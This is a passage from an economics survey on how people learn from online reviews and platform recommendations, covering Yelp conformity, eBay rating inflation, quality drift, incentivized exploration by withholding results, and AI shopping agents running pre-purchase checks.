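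Whether reviewers appear to conform depends on whether the model lets quality change. When Dai and colleagues assumed fixed quality, reviewers appeared to put a weight of up to a quarter on earlier reviews. When they let quality change every three months, the weight fell to about 0.01 for elite reviewers and −0.12 for the others. Both conformity and a change in quality, such as a new chef, make neighbouring reviews resemble each other. The researchers could separate the two because reviews arrive at irregular intervals. The effect of changing quality grows with the time between two reviews, while conformity depends on which reviews were on the page when the reviewer wrote.

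A weight of −0.12 has little effect. If a restaurant's record points firmly to 4 stars, a diner who has a 3-star experience rates it as if it deserved 2.88. The weight may be negative because people whose experience differs from the rating are more likely to write, not because diners exaggerate. Readers who know ρ can undo its effect and recover each diner's experience, so a weight this small is a minor threat to learning.

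Dai and colleagues also tested whether reviewers compare their experience with the simple average of earlier ratings, as someone with limited attention might. Their Bayesian model fitted the data far better. In the limited-attention model, elite reviewers gave earlier ratings a weight of 0.07, and the others gave them almost none.

Mistaken ratings on eBay provide a cleaner test. Buyers sometimes leave a negative rating by accident, and eBay later removes it. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, examined 20,736 transactions by sellers to whom this had happened. They compared ratings left before and after the mistaken one, all for purchases made before it, so the sellers could not have changed how they handled those purchases. Negative ratings were still about one percentage point more likely after the mistaken one, compared with a usual rate of about 2.6 percent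 for neutral and negative ratings together.

Buyers with a complaint may take longer to rate, which would exaggerate this difference. But a second method, which used other sellers as a control group, gave a similar figure of about 1.4 points. The effect came from inexperienced buyers, and it was smaller for sellers who already had more than 73 positive ratings. Hui and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that a bad experience teaches a buyer more when she is less sure of the seller, and that people are more willing to report experiences that taught them something.

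The same shipment could therefore get a negative rating or none, depending on what the seller's page showed that week. A reader who assumes every complaint is equally likely to be posted will read too much into a cluster of them. In the experiment with planted votes on a news site, positive votes led to more positive votes, while other users corrected the negative ones. eBay may differ because its buyers had their own experiences to report, many of which they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

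### Prices, retaliation and inflated ratings

Even honest reviewers can apply a standard that shifts with price, because many people rate value for money. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a poor hotel that is cheap enough satisfies a guest exactly as much as a good one. If later readers can't see what earlier guests paid, they can't tell from those guests' likes which hotel is better.

In *Harvesting Ratings*, Johnen and Ng (2026) model an established firm competing with a newcomer whose quality may be high or low. A low-quality newcomer may charge little at first to collect good ratings and profit from them later. Readers can't tell whether the praise was for the product or the discount, so good and poor products can end up with similar shares of praise, which weakens separation. If a site showed the price paid next to each review, readers could correct for the discount.

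Differences in taste complicate the standard further. Bohren and colleagues found that ratings made buyers better off only when the buyers agreed on which product was better. Parents and business travellers may both rate a hotel honestly and still disagree about whether a quiet bar is a fault.

Fear of retaliation can also keep people from posting complaints. eBay once let sellers leave negative ratings for buyers, so buyers who complained risked getting one in return. eBay has since removed that option. Airbnb hosts and guests still review each other, so guests who expect to need a good record with other hosts have a reason to be polite.

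Buyers remained reluctant to leave negative ratings after eBay removed the threat of retaliation by sellers. In Hui and colleagues' data on eBay sellers who started in March 2011, 98.6 percent of ratings were positive. They cite an earlier study by Dellarocas and Wood, which estimated that buyers were satisfied in only 81.5 percent of transactions and mildly dissatisfied in 17.4 percent. Economists call this gap rating inflation. Hui and colleagues suggest that many people simply dislike saying bad things about others.

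Rating inflation does not by itself prevent learning, because readers could subtract the excess if it were known and the same for every seller. But inflation concentrates the information in a small number of complaints and in the purchases that nobody rated.

### An average that allows for changing quality

The models of learning from reviews assume that quality is fixed, so more reviews bring readers closer to the truth. Dai and colleagues instead assume that a restaurant's quality drifts up or down at random each quarter, and they estimate that a typical quarterly change is 0.12 to 0.13 stars. Random changes partly cancel out, so the typical change is about a quarter of a star over one year and half a star over four years. Dai and colleagues give about half a star a year, but that would be true only if all four quarterly changes went in the same direction.

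Suppose a restaurant gets one review a month, about the median rate in Seattle. Each review has a standard error of 0.95 stars, and quality drifts by 0.13 stars a quarter. The table gives the typical error in estimating the restaurant's current quality.

| Years of reviews | Simple average, if quality never changed | Simple average, if quality drifts | Best possible weights, if quality drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
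| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

After about two years, the simple average gets worse with every new review because it gives meals from years ago as much weight as last week's. Even an average with the best weights stops improving. In the long run it gives a year-old review about 40 percent of the weight of a new one, and its error stays at a quarter of a star. Ten times as many reviews would only halve that error. Changing quality is the most basic departure from the models, since no display can make readers certain of it.

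Dai and colleagues' adjusted score uses the same principle, which engineers know as the Kalman filter. It also corrects for each reviewer's expected leniency or strictness, estimated from their history, and for the influence of earlier ratings. Elite reviewers' ratings are more precise, so one elite review counts as much as about 1.12 ordinary ones. Most of the difference between the adjusted score and Yelp's simple average comes from drifting quality and the downward trend, with little from conformity or differences between reviewers.

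| At each restaurant's latest review | If later reviewers are stricter | If restaurants decline |
|---|---|---|
| The two scores differ by more than 0.15 stars | 41% | 19% |
| The two scores differ by more than 0.25 stars | 19% | 5% |

These small differences matter because scores are rounded. After rounding, the two scores differed by at least half a star at 25 percent of the points when a review arrived if later reviewers are stricter, and at 14 percent if restaurants decline. In the Bay Area, a half-star difference changed how often a restaurant was full by about 20 percentage points.

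A simpler remedy would be to average only recent reviews. Dai and colleagues tried windows of six, twelve and eighteen months, and all three gave averages further from the adjusted score than the all-time average was. Many restaurants have so few reviews that a short window discards most of the evidence. In the example above, a twelve-month window has a typical error of 0.30 stars, which is worse than the all-time average after two years but better after five. The right window therefore depends on a restaurant's age and how many reviews it gets.

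Nobody has an independent measure of how good those 4,101 restaurants were, so the comparison shows how much the choice of weights matters, but not that the adjusted score is closer to the truth. The adjusted score was more accurate in simulations by Dai and colleagues, but they generated the simulated ratings from their own model. They also surveyed 239 people online, and 87 percent wanted recent reviews to count for more. The survey gives less support to weighting reviewers differently, since 70 percent said not to take account of how complete a reviewer's profile was.

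Recency weights also have drawbacks. A fake one-star review lowers the adjusted score more than the simple average on the day it appears, although the adjusted score recovers sooner. The adjusted score is also harder to explain, and a site that sells advertising to the restaurants it rates, as Yelp does, could be accused of favouring its advertisers if few people understood its formula.

### How quickly ratings reveal a good seller

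Hui and colleagues asked how many transactions it takes to learn an eBay seller's quality. In their model, a seller is either high or low quality, and each buyer has a good or bad experience. They got the probabilities from a survey of 1,000 Americans who shop online. On average, respondents thought 69 percent of new sellers were high quality. They put the chance of a good experience at 88 percent with a high-quality seller and 49 percent with a low-quality one.

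The chance that a buyer leaves a rating depends on how the purchase went and on how much it changed her mind:

after a good experience: 0.74 + 0.34 × change in belief

after a bad experience: 0.07 + 0.34 × change in belief

The change in belief is how much the buyer's estimate of the probability that the seller is of high quality moves. Hui and colleagues chose the numbers so that the model would reproduce eBay's actual ratings. For a new seller, a good experience raises the belief from 0.69 to 0.80, and the buyer leaves a rating 77 percent of the time. A bad experience lowers it to 0.34, and she leaves a rating 19 percent of the time. Once a seller has an excellent reputation, a single purchase hardly changes the buyer's belief, and the rating rates fall to 74 percent after a good experience and 7 percent after a bad one.

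In the simulations, readers classified 95 percent of sellers correctly after 25 transactions, about 17 of which had ratings. They would have been right 69 percent of the time by assuming every seller was good. If buyers were as willing to report bad experiences as good ones, learning would be almost as fast as if every buyer left a rating.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that buyers know which transactions went unrated. In the simulation, a missing rating lowers buyers' estimate of the seller's quality, because unhappy buyers are the ones who usually leave no rating. If a new seller's first buyer leaves no rating, the probability that the seller is of high quality falls from 0.69 to 0.56. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that the case where buyers see only the score and the percentage of positive ratings would be much harder to analyse.

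A rough calculation suggests that readers learn much more about a seller when they can also see unrated transactions. Among sellers with an excellent reputation, 99 percent of a high-quality seller's ratings are positive, compared with 91 percent for a low-quality one. If a reader sees only the ratings, 17 ratings would typically multiply the odds in favour of a high-quality seller by about 3, or by about 9 if the seller still had a newcomer's reputation. If the reader also sees the unrated transactions, 25 transactions would multiply the odds by about 80. A traveller looking at a hotel's page usually doesn't know how many guests left no review, so her position is closer to that of the reader who sees only the ratings.

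The estimate has also changed with the model. In an earlier version of the research, *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, it was about 100 transactions, or 65 to 70 ratings. The 2024 version by Hui, Klein and Stahl keeps the figure of 25. The survey took place in 2022 but the ratings date from 2011 and 2012, and people's expectations of eBay sellers may have changed in between. The model also assumes that a seller's quality is fixed, which is less plausible for a restaurant than for an eBay seller.

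### What readers know

Most of the departures in this section are harmless to readers who understand them, because they can discount inflated praise, treat missing reviews as a warning and give old reviews less weight. There is some evidence that people do part of this. Respondents in Hui and colleagues' survey expected a good experience from a high-quality seller 88 percent of the time, although nearly 99 percent of the ratings on eBay were positive, so the respondents probably did not take the ratings at face value.

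People can also learn how far to trust reviews. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Consumer Learning from Online Product Reviews*, analysed 1,919 book purchases by 243 people. Buyers learned more from the reviews of a particular title than from their own experience with other books of the same genre. After finishing a book, they compared its reviews with their own opinion and adjusted how much weight to give reviews in future. They were frequent buyers in a programme that urged them to review everything they bought, so they had more practice at this than most people. Someone who books two hotels a year gets few chances to make the comparison.

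Other corrections require information that many readers don't look at. In Dai and colleagues' survey, 94 percent of respondents paid attention to the average rating, 57 percent to the number of reviews and 34 percent to how the ratings had changed over time. Readers who ignore the trend can't distinguish a restaurant whose ratings have risen from two stars to four from one with the same average whose ratings have fallen from four to two.

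## What a platform should show, and when

Even a traveller who reads every review correctly books the hotel that looks best to her and has no reason to consider what her stay would teach others. A new hotel, or one with a few unlucky early reviews, may therefore stay empty although a handful of guests would be enough to show that it is good. If thousands of later travellers would each gain a little from knowing, their total gain would outweigh a few disappointing nights, but no traveller wants to risk a bad night for the sake of the others.

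In economics, exploration means trying a doubtful option to gain information. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains how a platform can get customers to explore without paying them. The platform has data on what happened to all its past customers, so a new customer may benefit from following its advice even if she knows that some of its recommendations are exploratory.

### Hiding one result to get another

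Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, study a site that controls everything its customers learn. Suppose travellers choose between two hotels, A and B, and all value a given hotel equally. A's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and B's anywhere from −5 to 5. One stay reveals a hotel's value. On average A is worth 2 and B is worth 0, so the first traveller books A.

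If the site publishes her result, the second traveller tries B only if A turned out to be worth less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise everybody books A forever, even if A is worth 0.5 and B would have been worth 4.

Now suppose the site keeps the result to itself and recommends B to the second traveller whenever A was worth 1 or less. She knows this rule, so when she gets the recommendation, she can work out that A is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. She also expects 0 from B, so she has no reason to refuse. B now gets a trial one time in three.

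The third traveller is easier to persuade, because a recommendation of B may mean that the site has already tested B and found it better. The site can therefore also recommend B to her in some cases where nobody has tried it. By Kremer and colleagues' condition, these are the cases where A was worth between 1 and 2.46. (They print a higher cut-off, 3.23, which does not satisfy the condition.) When she gets the recommendation, there is a 41 percent chance that B is known to be better, by 2.53 on average, and a 59 percent chance that she is the tester and gives up 1.73 on average, so her expected gain and loss balance.

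The site continues in this way until it has tested B whatever A was worth, which takes until the sixth traveller.

| Traveller | Is first to test B if A was worth | Average value with recommendations | Average value if the site shows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 or less | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 6 | more than 4.45 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
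| 7 and later | never | 2.60 | 2.25 |

Travellers two to six lose about 0.93 in total by following the recommendations, and every later traveller gains 0.35, so the gains exceed the losses by the ninth traveller. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of travellers who may have to test is limited however long the queue is. The average loss per traveller, compared with a site that could give orders, therefore shrinks in proportion to one over the length of the queue.

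The method works only if A might turn out worse than B's average. If A were certain to be better, no recommendation could persuade anyone to be the first to try B. The method works best if travellers know nothing about their place in the queue, because each then wants the rule that is best for the average traveller. Kremer and colleagues cite the example of Waze, a navigation app whose president acknowledged that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road.

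The site also has to be the only source of information. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which A is worth anything from 0 to 1, and B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each traveller has a 50 percent chance of having heard about all the earlier stays from somebody else, and the site can't tell who has. If A turns out to be worth more than 0.4, travellers who know this will refuse to test B. A site that makes only recommendations every traveller would follow therefore never gets B tested in those cases, and travellers miss the better hotel 24 percent of the time, just as they would if the site showed everything. In this example, the site can still bring the average loss down to zero with other kinds of message, but the paper also gives an example in which no message works.

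### Recommending a hotel before it has earned it

In Kremer and colleagues' model, travellers learn a hotel's value from one stay. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, consider the more realistic case where evidence arrives gradually, and ask how often a site can recommend a product before the evidence justifies it.

Suppose a new hotel is good with probability 0.4. A good stay is worth 1, a poor one is worth nothing, and booking costs 0.5, so no traveller would book without advice. The site inspects the hotel, and the inspection finds proof of quality at half of all good hotels and at no poor ones. The site recommends every proven hotel to everyone. If it also recommends unproven hotels to a share a of travellers, the probability that a recommended hotel is good is

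(0.2 + 0.2a) / (0.2 + 0.8a)

Here 0.2 is the probability that the site has proof that the hotel is good, and the other 0.2 is the probability that the hotel is good but unproven. If a is 0, a recommended hotel is certain to be good. The probability that it is good falls to 0.67 if a is 0.2, and to 0.5 if a is 0.5. A booking is worthwhile only if this probability is at least 0.5, so the site can recommend unproven hotels to at most half of its travellers. If it recommended every hotel to everyone, the probability would be 0.4, and travellers would ignore the advice.

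Whether the site should go that far depends on how many people come later. An unproven hotel is good only a quarter of the time, so each traveller who tries one loses 0.25 on average. In Che and Hörner's example, proof that a hotel is good becomes more likely as more travellers try it, and if proof emerges, later travellers gain 0.5 each. With these numbers, the exploration is worthwhile if later travellers outnumber the first group by more than two to one.

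In the full model, travellers arrive continuously, and proof can come from the site's own research or from guests. As long as no proof arrives, the site's own belief that the hotel is good, b, keeps falling. The largest share of travellers who would still follow an unearned recommendation is

(1 − c)(q − b) / ((1 − q)(c − b))

where q is the travellers' initial belief and c is the cost of booking. With q at 0.4 and c at 0.5, the share is zero on the day the hotel opens, 8 percent when b has fallen to 0.39, 28 percent at 0.35 and 50 percent at 0.25. The site can recommend the hotel more widely as it becomes more doubtful itself, because travellers don't see b. They know only how long the site has had to find proof, and the longer it has had, the more likely it is that a recommendation is genuine. Once b is so low that further trials are no longer worth their cost, the site stops.

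The site's own research makes its advice credible. If neither research nor a few devoted fans could produce proof, travellers who start out unwilling to book would have no reason to believe any recommendation. Che and Hörner cite the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs, as a recommender that invests in such research.

On average, learning is slower and travellers are worse off when a site's recommendations are public than when they are private. If everyone can see when the site began to recommend a hotel, a campaign that starts on a predictable date persuades nobody, because proof that the hotel is good is very unlikely to have arrived at that exact moment. The site therefore has to start campaigns without proof at random times.

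### Two good hotels and different tastes

With one hotel, the only problem is getting enough people to try it. If some travellers are keen enough to book it whatever its reputation, Acemoglu and colleagues' results imply that the site should show everything, on as fine a rating scale as possible, because faster learning is better. Koh and Li's model of two hotels leads to different advice.

Suppose good quality adds 1 to the value of a stay and a traveller's taste for a hotel adds between 0 and 0.5. Each traveller books the hotel with the higher sum of her taste for it and the public belief that it is good. If the beliefs about the two hotels differ by more than 0.5, taste cannot make up the difference, and everybody books the same hotel.

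Koh and Li prove that when the site shows everything, lasting harm can occur only if both hotels are good. If the crowd favours a poor hotel, reviews will reveal this. If it favours a good hotel and the other is poor, travellers lose nothing. But if both are good, reviews of the favourite only confirm its lead, and travellers who would have preferred the other hotel never find out. With tastes spread evenly, this affects half of all travellers, and the loss averages 0.083 per traveller forever.

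When both hotels are good, fast learning can make it certain that travellers abandon one of them. Suppose each hotel is good with probability 0.4, and a stay at a poor hotel exposes a decisive fault 95 percent of the time. One uneventful stay at A raises the belief that A is good from 0.4 to 0.93. A then leads B by 0.53, so nobody tries B unless A turns out to be poor. If only 2 percent of stays at a poor hotel expose the fault, an uneventful stay raises the belief only to 0.405. Travellers with different tastes then keep choosing both hotels, and the two beliefs rise together. The chance of abandoning a good hotel falls at least exponentially as the chance that a stay exposes a fault shrinks, provided that neither hotel starts with too large an advantage. But at 2 percent, it takes an average of 50 stays for a review to expose a poor hotel, instead of about one.

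Slow learning is not enough by itself. If reviews are vague in both directions, a lucky run can still put one hotel ahead of the other. Rare proof of high quality is the worst case. When the first hotel gets such proof, travellers' belief that it is good jumps to 1, while their belief about the other, still without proof, is 0.4 or lower. Travellers therefore always abandon one of the hotels when both are good.

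Koh and Li's other remedy works for any kind of informative review. The site shows no reviews of either hotel until a date fixed in advance, then publishes them all and hides nothing afterwards. Travellers' beliefs don't change before that date, so differences in taste keep sending some travellers to each hotel. Suppose that a good hotel pleases eight guests in ten and a poor one four in ten, as in the earlier example, and that each hotel has fifty reviews by the date. The reviews would then make a good hotel look more likely to be poor than good only about once in a thousand times. The date can't depend on the reviews, because if travellers knew that the site published good news early, they would take continued silence as bad news.

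If some travellers would choose each hotel at the start, the chance of a good long-run outcome approaches one as the silence gets longer. If the initial beliefs are too far apart, no policy achieves this. Suppose tastes add at most 0.3, and A is good with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2. Everyone starts with A, and both hotels are good 12 percent of the time. The best policy gets B tried in two thirds of those cases, but only by calling A doubtful two thirds of the time when the site knows A is good. This lowers travellers' belief that A is good to just under 0.5, so a few of them try B.

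Withholding reviews harms the travellers who book in the meantime. If one of the hotels is poor, fifty people stay there before the site publishes anything, although a dozen reviews would usually have exposed it. Koh and Li suggest a milder policy, in which the site publishes serious complaints and groups all favourable reviews together. For a single hotel, grouping reviews this way would only slow learning. Their model also leaves out the selection effect, since in their model a guest's taste doesn't influence her review.

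### What disclosure and payments cannot do

When travellers see one another's decisions instead of reviews, the site has less information to use. Brandl and colleagues study a site that sees all past decisions, chooses what to tell each visitor about them, and can pay her to choose a particular hotel. They ask whether the site can make learning efficient, meaning that the expected total number of wrong choices is finite.

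No disclosure rule can keep the expected number of mistakes finite if strong private signals are too rare, as they are even with the unbounded pair of signal distributions used earlier. A visitor who gets more precise information from the site relies on it more, so her decision reveals less about her own signal. If the site tells her less, her decision reveals more, but she makes more mistakes. A rare decision against a confident crowd can move the site's log odds a long way, but Brandl and colleagues prove that the average movement per decision is at most a fixed multiple of the chance that the visitor would have been wrong without her own signal. If the expected number of mistakes were finite, the expected total movement of the log odds would therefore be finite too. The site would then never become certain, and visitors would keep making mistakes, which contradicts the assumption that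 the expected number is finite.

Payments also fail if the total amount on offer is limited, but the amount actually paid can be tiny. Suppose the public belief in the independent hotel is 0.99 and signals follow the unbounded pair. If the hotel is in fact poor, about 2 percent of visitors have a signal strong enough to send them to the chain. Now suppose the site offers 0.5, half the value of a correct choice, to anyone who chooses the chain. That raises the share to 5.8 percent, so the crowd's mistake is discovered almost three times as fast. If the crowd is right, fewer than one visitor in a thousand claims the money. Averaged over both cases, weighted by the public belief, the offer costs the site about 0.0007 per visitor.

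The offers must rise as the crowd becomes more certain, and infinitely many of them must come close to the full value of a correct choice. Brandl and colleagues show that a site able to make such offers can achieve efficient learning while keeping its expected total payments arbitrarily small.

Hiding some decisions can still reduce the number of mistakes, even if the total remains infinite. In one of Brandl and colleagues' examples, almost all signals are two-thirds accurate and a very few are conclusive. If every visitor sees all earlier choices, the crowd follows the first visitor and starts out wrong about a third of the time. If the site hides the first visitor's choice from the second, the third sees two independent choices, and the figure falls to 7/27, or about 26 percent.

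### The case for showing everything

Every scheme that withholds information makes early customers worse off to help later ones. In the example with hotels A and B, travellers two to six would all have preferred to see the results. A site that cares more about the present than the distant future has less reason to do this, and Brandl and colleagues expect that discounting later mistakes favours full disclosure.

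Platforms also often have less need to withhold information. Koh and Li note that if tastes can outweigh quality, travellers keep trying both hotels regardless of the reviews. Che and Hörner report that if the cost of trying a product is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across customers, and the site can't observe each person's cost, the best policy is to show everything. This case may be common, since booking sites can observe only some of the differences between real travellers.

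The schemes also assume that the site acts in its customers' interests and sticks to its announced rule. Che and Hörner acknowledge that a platform paid by advertisers may recommend too much, although it risks losing users if it does. From the outside, a site that hid reviews to encourage exploration would look much like one that hid them to please its advertisers, and customers could not check whether it followed its rule.

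Secrecy is hard to maintain anyway, because customers can read reviews of the same hotel on other sites. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (2024) notes that consumers also prefer detailed supporting information to a bare recommendation. A site can do some exploring without hiding anything, by inspecting new hotels itself or by showing them first to the people most likely to enjoy them.

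### Shopping agents

AI agents that search for customers change what information is available to share. An agent can ask whether a caterer can accommodate a guest's allergy before the customer books. Previously, she might have found out only when the food arrived. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, model a market in which customers arrive one at a time, each with a need that a firm either meets or doesn't. Before buying, a customer or her agent can run a series of pass-or-fail checks on a firm, at a cost. Other requirements become known only after the purchase. The platform passes the results on to later customers.

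When there is one round of checks, the customer should rank firms by

value × chance of good quality − price − search cost / chance of passing

and go down the list until a firm passes, skipping any with a score of zero or less. The search cost is divided by the chance of passing because a firm that passes one time in five takes five searches, on average, for each success. If a firm's score is zero or less even for the customer with the most to gain, nobody checks it again and its reputation never recovers. Otherwise, customers eventually learn exactly how good it is.

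Lucier and colleagues prove that lowering the cost of search never reduces the set of firms that customers learn about, and never makes customers worse off in the long run. Suppose a caterer's price is 0.3, its chance of good quality is 0.8, and the most any customer stands to gain is 1. Customers start out thinking that the share of customers the caterer suits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a search costs 0.1, customers stop searching the caterer after three failures in a row, and a caterer that suits half of all customers has a one in eight chance of failing its first three searches. If a search costs 0.02, customers stop only after 23 failures in a row, and the same caterer has about a one in eight million chance of starting with that many.

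Agents that check more before buying can do harm if the platform records only whether a firm passed overall. Suppose a versatile caterer's menu suits 80 percent of customers and a narrow one's suits 40 percent, and either can handle a given allergy half the time. If customers check only the menu, each failure cuts the odds that the caterer is versatile by two thirds. If agents check both and report a single result, the versatile caterer fails 60 percent of the time instead of 20, and each failure cuts the odds by only a quarter. Customers then need about three times as many searches to recognise a versatile caterer, and they may give up on it before they do. The problem disappears if the platform records which check failed. Lucier and colleagues prove that with such records, more thorough search never hurts in the long run at fixed prices, provided one fee covers all the checks before purchase.

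In one set of simulations, 5,000 customers searched among 15 firms with five checks each. When customers could run all five before buying, an average of 13.3 firms remained in use if the platform recorded each check, compared with 6.7 if it recorded only the overall result. Most of the firms that customers abandoned were worth keeping but had been unlucky early on. More thorough search still raised customers' average gains under both kinds of record, because each customer avoided more bad purchases herself.

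Higher prices can reverse the benefit. If agents reject more firms before purchase, each firm that passes faces fewer rivals and can charge more. Lucier and colleagues give an example in which this leaves customers worse off, even though the platform records every check and no firm disappears.

The model assumes that reports are truthful, that firms' quality doesn't change, and that agents serve their customers and weigh the evidence correctly. The last assumption is doubtful for current language models, which in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment followed popularity counts far more than people had. Under the model's assumptions, the platform needs to publish only the number of passes and failures on each check, not the conversations, because these counts contain all the evidence that later customers can use. Lucier and colleagues caution that even the counts could reveal sensitive information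 about the people behind them.
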